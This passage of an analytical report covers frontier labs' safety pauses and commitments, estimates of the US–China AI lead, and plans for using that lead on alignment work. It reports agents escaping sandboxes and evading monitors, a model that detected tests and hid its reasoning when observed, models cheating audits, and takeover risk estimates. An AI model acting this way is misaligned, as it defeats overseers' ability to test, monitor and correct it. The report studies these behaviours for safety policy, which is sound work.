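| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Paused |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model | Moved from November to January at the earliest |

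OpenAI used its September training pause to find and fix security flaws. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

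Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses found in their review.

Most of OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own systems. They are evidence that a leading company will stop when something goes wrong, but not that a rival's good example will make it stop. Amodei says, however, that no security incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. The company used the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect its models from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also adopted a trial 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, according to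 Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Both companies say that slowing down hurt them commercially. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after raising $81 billion in a stock market flotation. The money makes a six-week delay easier to bear, but it now also has public shareholders who may want faster releases.

Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow development, because a company can still use the unreleased model to build the next one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that some staff at the two companies have discussed whether future frontier models should stay internal, while others want training to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back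 releases even at a cost. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

### One careful lab after another

The founders of three of the leading developers took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they did not trust Google to control the technology. In May of that year, Altman had written to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's direction, including how it handled safety.

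Each new company could make the same argument that AI was coming, the existing leader might handle it badly, and a more careful group should be at the front, and the result was three competitors. Anthropic's founders may have been right to distrust OpenAI, in which case a lab founded to be careful had lost their confidence in about five years. Otherwise, they added a competitor without good reason. Either way, an outsider can't be very confident that the newest careful lab will stay careful.

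Anthropic may have added to the pressure on OpenAI to release a chatbot, even while it was holding back the first Claude. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had reached OpenAI in 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic can reasonably point out that Google and others already had the researchers and computing power to make rapid progress, so advanced AI might have come almost as soon without their companies. The companies' safety researchers might also have had less influence elsewhere. But anyone who credits Anthropic with the good practices that rivals copied should also take into account the competition it created.

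### Promises to step aside or hold back

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned of a late race to AGI without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be on the cutting edge, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is in tension with its commitment to help another project. OpenAI would have to help only if that project got close to AGI first, so it could avoid the obligation by staying ahead. It would also have to agree that the other project was careful enough.

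OpenAI's promise to stop and assist remained in place after its restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general made it a condition that the new company use the Charter's principles, according to Delaware News (2025). Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, agrees that the promise remained in place.

The Charter's pledge to step aside and help a rival is missing from OpenAI's newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods in which it would work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could also mean slowing down, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival, and he didn't say what would trigger such a period. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may go too far, since OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June.

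However, OpenAI has shown little sign that it plans to act on the promise. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, Altman told staff that the company must not lose ground to competitors, but also that he favoured international oversight and thought it would be terrible for one company to dominate. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since written that they want many companies to succeed rather than one to win, as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI can hold that view and still refuse to fall behind, but the Charter would sometimes require it to accept second place.

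People who knew Anthropic in its early years disagree about whether it promised not to advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed it had such a policy. The writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for others to move first. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its rivals on most common tests. Some employees have replied that holding back was roughly the strategy at one time but never an explicit commitment.

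Because there is no written promise, outsiders can't establish that Anthropic broke one, but its behaviour clearly changed. In November 2026 it adopted a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, so it evidently expects to build such models.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The company now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

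This change affects the value of a narrow lead because a company that will pause only when it is well ahead may keep going when it is slightly ahead, even if its safeguards are unfinished. Anthropic still delayed its next model in November after weakening its written policy, but its caution now depends more on its leaders' judgement at the time.

Companies had already begun to make their safeguards depend on what rivals did. The reasoning is that one company's safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It said it would announce any change, check that the change did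 not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Those conditions limit the damage, but each company judges for itself whether it has met them. Companies can also copy each other's exceptions as well as their good practices. If one company decides that a rival's safeguards are inadequate and relaxes its own, the rival can cite that decision as a reason to relax too.

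### Less time for testing

Competition can also affect how carefully a company follows a policy it has not changed. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which could explain some of the difference. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, and automated tests may miss problems that nobody has thought to look for.

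Like OpenAI, Google has put release before safety work. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later, explaining that the first version was experimental. In the meantime, people could use the model without that information about its risks. These cases concern older models, and the accounts of OpenAI's testing rely partly on anonymous sources. Still, the cases suggest that a company can keep its safety policy while giving its staff less time to carry it out.

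Amodei's strategy depends on people who care about safety choosing careful companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made that choice but resigned in September 2026. According to Axios, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. They disagree partly about what counts as responsible, because a company can try hard to be careful and still move faster than anyone can safely manage.

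### Signs that a commitment is weakening

An outsider can start by comparing old and new versions of the same document. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, did this with OpenAI's tax filings and found that the company had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Gioino (2026) counted the statement's changes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. One missing word is weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety, since Altman still writes that the company needs to make safe systems. An unexplained change deserves more suspicion. Altman promised in April 2026 to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, so readers can hold him to that.

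The timing of a change can reveal more than its wording. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company announced that it was applying the standard to its newest models. It listed the change in its policy's revision history, and the narrower standard may have been more realistic. But a company that relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it may have done so because it could not comply.

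Vague commitments are easy to weaken without anyone noticing. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence in November 2026, but Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did suggest measuring progress by scoring how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has published its own scores. If OpenAI only repeats the principle while its models improve, there will be nothing to enforce. Naming a limit and letting outsiders check it would make the commitment stronger.

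A company's lobbying is worth comparing with its public promises. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents, but that does not answer the charge about audits. In 2024, Anthropic asked California to remove parts of a safety bill that would have allowed enforcement before any harm occurred. After the state amended the bill, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A company may have good objections to a particular law, but if it keeps opposing laws that would require what it has promised voluntarily, it probably wants to be able to change its mind about those promises.

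Departing staff may know that a commitment is weakening before anyone outside does, but exit agreements can stop them from saying so. In 2024 OpenAI faced criticism for agreements under which former employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms and apologised. Anthropic then acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had restricted criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms. Where such agreements still apply, silence from former employees is weak evidence that a company is keeping its promises.

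## Measure how far ahead the leader is

Since February 2026, Anthropic's willingness to pause has depended on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors, so someone has to estimate that lead. Because nobody can observe it directly, researchers test the models, compare the scores and estimate how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Recent estimates of the gap between the United States and China range from about three to nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people count.

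### From test scores to months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch AI measures how far China is behind on a given day by taking the best Chinese score and finding the last day when no American model had scored higher, treating scores within one point as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, 14 months later.

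A gap measured this way fluctuates because developers release models only every few weeks or months. The gap can grow by a day every day until the follower releases a model, and then drop suddenly. Rankings fluctuate too. According to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models.

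The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to estimate the gap when a follower's model scores between two frontier models. An analyst can measure from the release of the frontier model just below it, which overstates the gap, or the one just above it, which understates the gap. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and compare the lines.

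### Companies and open models

First place passes quickly between companies. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median leader held first place on the Epoch index for about seven weeks. Some held it much longer. OpenAI led Epoch AI's list of record scores from September 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025. OpenAI's o3 took the record back 16 days later.

A leader that a rival overtakes after seven weeks was at most seven weeks ahead of that rival, judging by release dates. That is only a week longer than Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model in November. A company that cut its safety tests to take first place could expect to lose it within about two months, unless it had something much better that it had not released.

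Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little further behind. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on the index, which would take almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The two methods probably disagree partly because a new closed model can widen the gap in points overnight, while the gap in months grows only as time passes.

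This gap matters for safety because a developer can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them. A leader that keeps a dangerous capability to itself may have only the length of this gap before everyone has it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model like Claude Mythos widely by the end of the year, leaving the United States about four months to improve its defences. They were less sure that such a model would be open-weight.

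### The United States and China

On Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The open-weight gap is only four months, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The two figures differ because the open-weight figure covers only 2026, while the seven-month average includes the long wait for a Chinese model to beat GPT-4.

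The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind, according to Asia Times, and a company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is. The trend may have reversed later in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

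All of these comparisons use public models. American developers often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, but the problem is real and has probably become worse since OpenAI and Anthropic held back new models in the autumn. If Chinese companies now catch up with the public American models, the measured gap will shrink even if they are no closer to the models OpenAI and Anthropic use internally.

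The choice of test can matter even more. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's model scored 1,503 and ByteDance's 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that 39-point difference means the American model would win about 56% of votes between the two. The percentage gap means very little, because adding a thousand points to every model's score would shrink it without any votes changing.

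Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a range of harder tests, got very different results. Tom's Hardware reports that it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47. These are later models, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt the Chinese ones slightly, but it would be hard to call the countries level based on those scores.

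China can also be close in one field and well behind in another. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding, in which an AI system writes and tests software with little help, while Tom's Hardware names cybersecurity as a field where Chinese models fall short. For someone who worries mainly about hacking, the overall gap may therefore understate how far behind China is. It may overstate this for someone who worries about recursive self-improvement, because AI research is mostly software work.

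### How followers catch up

Distillation means training a model on a finished model's answers. It lets a follower skip much of the slow trial and error of reinforcement learning and related methods, which are among the most expensive parts of training. American developers now spend more than half their computing power on these methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. DeepSeek has used distillation on its own models, and a small one improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a maths test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

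The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that guarding the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the follower needs only the answers from the leader's model. Once one Chinese developer has distilled that model, others can distil from the resulting model.

In April Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a Senate committee that, according to Anthropic, three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September Anthropic had attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five companies. Anthropic wants a law against this kind of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, so it has a reason to stress the scale. The number of messages also doesn't measure how much the companies learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the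 effect of the earlier campaigns was very mixed. Toner considers the evidence for distillation strong but thinks it is far from the only reason for China's progress. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a House committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent.

Developers have started to defend against distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk reports that resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and that a company hiding its model's reasoning still has to show customers the code the model writes.

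However, a follower that only copies is unlikely to overtake the leader. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese press reports cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but rarely let it overtake. If he is right, distillation can make a lead very small without ending it.

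Even a follower that stole the leader's weights might soon fall behind again. In a scenario from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China steals both finished models and research secrets but stays three to six months behind through 2028, because the United States has far more computing power and pulls ahead again. This is a forecast, but its reasoning is plausible. Epoch AI similarly argues that even a company that knew immediately how a rival's new model worked might need three months to train its own, while the rival kept improving.

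### How much of the lead comes from chips

The Institute for Progress has tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of distillation. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* both describe the estimate, which has three steps.

1. *Compare computing power.* The top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
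2. *Turn the ratio into months.* Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3¼ months.
3. *Subtract what distillation wins back.* Evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments suggests about 6.5 months, which leaves a lead of 6.5.

According to 80,000 Hours, that is also how far behind Chinese models currently are, and distillation helps them as much as having four times the chips would. (Four is two doublings, or 6.5 months at the same rate.)

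The sum works, but it depends heavily on the first number. Fist and colleagues, at the same think tank, had put the American advantage at about 10 times in August. Just Security cites a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about 5.3. That analysis compares whole countries, while the Institute for Progress compares their top developers, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better for this purpose. The table applies 3¼ months per doubling to each ratio and subtracts the current gap of 6.5 months.

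| Where the ratio comes from | American advantage | Lead from computing power alone | Months left for distillation to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, on the Institute for Progress estimate | 16 times | 13 | 6.5 |
| Fist and colleagues | 10 times | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| Just Security, on the Federal Reserve analysis | 5.3 times | 7.8 | 1.3 |

With the lowest ratio, distillation would hardly matter, and stopping it would add little to the American lead.

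The conversion into months is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a 10-fold advantage as a lead of one to two years, while the rate in the table gives about 11 months.

The distillation figure is probably the weakest of the three, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence for it scarce. DeepSeek's small model had a much stronger teacher and was tested on maths, where answers are easy to check. That result is weak evidence for how many months a company already near the frontier would gain across all kinds of tasks. Other estimates agree with the Institute for Progress, but they don't seem very independent. Fist and colleagues say that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the lead, a number they took from an American industry estimate. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the report, is also the source for the Hindustan Times' statement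 that the gap could almost double without distillation.

ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than 6.5 months in total, because they can also wait for the price of training data to fall and learn from research that others have already paid for. But it also adds two months to the gap to account for unreleased models, which implies a smaller gain. If the real gap is nine months and computing power alone would produce a gap of 13, copying of every kind has reduced it by only four months. The estimate of more than 6.5 months could still be right if the 13-month figure is also based on release dates and needs the same correction.

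### A shorter lead can be a bigger advantage

As the example of research running ten times faster showed, the same lead in months can mean a much larger gap in ability. One way to measure that gap is to compare the length of the tasks each system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months and the leader is seven months ahead. That is 1.75 doublings, so the leader's AI can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long (2 to the power of 1.75). If the follower's AI can complete a task that takes a person one day, the leader's can complete one that takes about three and a half days.

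If progress speeds up until the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every two months, the same seven-month lead amounts to 3.5 doublings. The leader's AI can then do tasks about 11 times as long as its rival's can, or more than two working weeks. With the seven-month doubling time that Fist and colleagues cite for software engineering, the tasks would be only twice as long.

Now suppose that progress speeds up to a two-month doubling time and the follower also cuts the lead from seven months to four. Four months is then two doublings, so the leader's AI can do tasks four times as long as the follower's can, up from 3.4 times before. The lead would be shorter in months, but the leader would have a larger advantage in ability and three fewer months to test its systems or decide what to do with them. A longer task isn't necessarily a more important one, so these multiples are only a rough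 guide to power. But they show why someone who fears a rival's capabilities and someone who wants time for safety work can disagree about whether the same lead is growing.

### How far ahead is far enough

Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, noticed that this requires putting a number on the lead. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing AI development. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that, in practice, they just want the lead to be as large as possible.

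Qian thinks people keep changing how they judge the lead because they count Chinese strengths that have little to do with the frontier. She calls these the "but China" bundle, which covers talent, electricity, data, commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. People also worry about Chinese researchers going home, but of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Someone who doesn't want to slow down can always cite another Chinese advantage, whatever the test results are.

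She is persuasive about electricity and talent, but they can help China at the frontier only if it has the chips. Her point about the spread of AI through the economy is harder to dismiss, since even Anthropic accepts that wide adoption could make up for weaker models. But that isn't a reason to take risks for another month's lead at the frontier.

Anthropic gives a figure of 12 to 24 months, and Fist and colleagues think the right policies might produce a lead of more than two years. Neither figure comes with a promise to slow down once it is reached. A government could choose a more useful figure by first deciding how it would use the time. A seven-month lead is long enough for a six-week delay like Anthropic's, but not for the extra year or two Amodei has in mind.

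## Estimate how much safety the lead could buy

Suppose a company is seven months ahead of its rival and keeps building at full speed. It reaches each new level of capability first, but it has no more time to check its systems than if it were behind. Its lead makes AI safer only if the company slows down at some point and lets the rival come closer.

People in the industry don't expect companies to give up much time for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of whom worked at frontier companies, how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would sacrifice to proceed more safely. The typical answer was a three-month lead, with a third of it, or one month, going to safety, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*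 (2026). A show of hands is not a careful survey, but one month is in line with the pauses of 2026, most of which lasted a few weeks.

Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers. So all the companies could agree that slowing down would be safer and still not want to go first.

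### What developers would do with the time

A company could spend its lead on safety work rather than leave its chips idle. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that once automated AI research becomes dangerous enough, companies should move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of such pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

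Much of the safety work would be testing and retraining. Researchers at Anthropic describe auditing a model for signs of misalignment during training, roughly identifying the cause, rewinding the later stages of training and trying again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans. More computing power could make each attempt faster, but nobody knows in advance how many attempts a model will need.

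A model may also pass the audit only because it has learned what the auditors look for. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

Testing has a similar problem. Rodriguez says that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Three more months of the same tests might not have helped them much. They needed tests the model could not recognise, and it is hard to predict how long those take to invent.

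Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, could help because it doesn't rely on a model's behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that researchers had found more than 30 million concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so researchers had found perhaps 3% of the total. He hoped for a reliable "MRI for AI" that could detect lying, power-seeking and other faults, and argued that a lead of one or two years could decide whether this tool was ready in time.

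Whether an extra year or two would be enough depends on when the "MRI" for examining a model's inner workings would otherwise be ready. Amodei bet on five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. If advanced AI arrived in 2027, an extra year or two would not be enough. But Anthropic also aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and if it reaches that goal only slightly late, the extra time could be enough.

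OpenAI repaired several software flaws during its 11-day pause in September, but protecting a model from a determined government would take much longer than a few months. A developer that needs this protection in 2027 has to start building it before then.

### Using AI to do the safety research

AI could do much of the safety work, and several plans for using a short lead depend on this. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes a hypothetical developer, Magma, whose sole aim is to reduce the chance of a takeover by AI or by people. Magma scales up quickly at first, while preparing strong security and getting ready to have AI do safety research.

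The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more detailed plan for a careful company that is one to 12 months ahead. The plan, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research co-wrote, has four stages.

1. *Prepare.* The company gets ready for the point at which AI speeds up the labour in AI research about threefold.
2. *Keep scaling.* It uses AI for more and more safety work, while guarding against models that hide their aims.
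3. *Pause.* It stops when its AI is capable enough to do all the AI research and safety research, and spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy.
4. *Hand over.* The AI takes charge of building its successors. The company keeps part of its lead in reserve so that the AI also has time to be careful.

The plan puts the pause late because stronger AI can do more safety work per month and researchers can study systems closer to the ones they are worried about. But to get there, the company has to build dangerous systems and accept some risk of losing control.

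Suppose a safety project would take people ten months, and AI can do 80% of it ten times faster. People still have to do the other 20%, such as checking the results, at their usual speed. The project would then take 2.8 months, two for the people and 0.8 for the AI. Making the AI a hundred times faster would reduce the total only to about 2.1 months, because people would still need two months for their part.

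The roadmap expects human understanding to become the limit in this way. People would have to hold back a smarter AI's research until they understood enough of it to be sure it was correct.

There is some evidence that AI can help with alignment research. Researchers already use AI models to label the concepts they find inside other models, which would be impractical to do by hand for 30 million concepts. But labelling is a narrow task, and the roadmap's main concern is open-ended research that is hard to check. A model that has learned to chase high scores might produce work that merely looks good, and one hiding its aims might sabotage the research. The case for a large speed-up in alignment research therefore rests mainly on reasoning, not measurements.

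### Spend it now or later

A developer can use each month of its lead only once. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks we should probably slow down now. He wants security, governance and risk management in place so that developers can slow down again later, when it matters. Under the roadmap, a developer would save most of its lead for that later slowdown.

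Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mostly on theory, so time is probably worth more when there are strong models to experiment on. But preparations that take a long time have to begin early, and a company that waits for the ideal moment may miss it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year.

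Slowing down early also uses up less of the lead if the follower depends on copying. The roadmap points out that if China advances mainly through leaked models and methods, it will slow down when the leader does. Suppose the leader stops and the follower, with less to copy, moves at half its previous speed. A seven-month gap would then take 14 months to close. The leader could therefore spend more time on safety than its measured lead suggests, although the follower could keep learning from models it already had.

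### What people think the extra time is worth

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, at roughly even if developers go at full speed and take no significant extra precautions. He hopes we will do better, but still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

In early 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead and could use it to build more carefully. He thought that a lead of two or three years, used well, would substantially lower the risk, but he did not expect that to happen.

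He had published a fuller set of estimates in October 2025. He put the risk at 45% if the leading company was largely unwilling to use its lead for safety but a small group of its staff worked seriously on the danger. The risk fell to 20% if the company used much of a two-to-nine-month lead for safety. He put it at 13% if the US government helped secure one to three years for that work, and at 7% if an international agreement allowed roughly a decade.

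On these figures, persuading a company to use a short lead for safety work reduces the risk by 25 percentage points, while extending that lead from months to years reduces it by only another seven. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a company willing to use its lead this way is probably more careful in other ways too. Still, it weakens the case for seeking a longer lead without saying how it would be used.

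These numbers are judgements. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so there is no data on how often extra time prevents one. Greenblatt's roadmap, which is a rough draft, says that a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of its plan for a careful company with a lead of up to a year, which is hard to reconcile with his 20% estimate.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project seem to disagree even more sharply. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that many years are necessary.

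Part of the disagreement is about the goal. Lifland is talking about making the risk very small. A cut from 40% to 10% would be large, but 10% is still not very small. So an extra year or two could be well worth having even if Lifland is right. However, Amodei wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He did not say that a year or two would be enough, but Lifland takes him to imply that a slowdown within the United States probably would be.

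They also disagree about how close researchers are to solving alignment. Lifland does not think we are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping. Amodei sees current models as a rich source of lessons. Greenblatt objects that AI could soon make many years' worth of progress in a single year, and that the resulting systems might be too different for lessons from today's models to be of much use. If he is right, a year spent studying current models would improve safety less than Amodei hopes.

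The AI Futures Project's own plan, *AI 2040*, gives an idea of what "many years" means. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo wants roughly a decade of slower, more open development, partly to solve alignment and partly for other purposes, so the ten years are not an estimate of how long alignment would take.

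### What waiting periods and late training runs buy

The AI Futures Project has also modelled how much time Anthropic's 14-day wait and its six-week pretraining delay would gain, along with a longer wait that Amodei has proposed. Under his proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. (Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.)

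| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About two months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About two weeks and four weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Two to three days to dangerous capabilities |

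Lifland stresses that the results for the longer waiting period are very uncertain. They also depend on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks gains only two or three days, because the company's researchers keep running experiments with help from its existing models. When the run starts, it can use the methods they improved in those six weeks, so the new model arrives late but is better than it would have been.

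AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. After a pause, a developer may catch up completely with where it would have been, or it may resume from where it stopped and lose the whole time. A 42-day pause would gain nothing in the first case and 42 days in the second. The AI Futures Project's result is 5 to 7% of 42 days, which is close to complete catch-up. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

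This doesn't make Anthropic's six weeks worthless. Six weeks of extra safety and security work could easily be worth more than a two-day delay.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Under a 90-day rule, the AI that helps with research is always at least three months old. The delay probably matters more as AI does more of the research, which would explain why the later milestone moves further than the earlier one.

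A lasting cut in the growth of computing power could do even more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which halving that growth also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that length now doubles every four months, it would then double every eight, so AI would take a year to make the progress it would have made in six months at the old rate. The model may overestimate the delay if AI finds better ways to use the chips it has.

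### Spending a seven-month lead

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, in line with Epoch AI's average. It can't safely use all seven months, because the real lead could be only four, based on the UK AI Security Institute's range for 2026. Keeping three months in reserve would protect it against overestimating the lead and leave four months for safety work.

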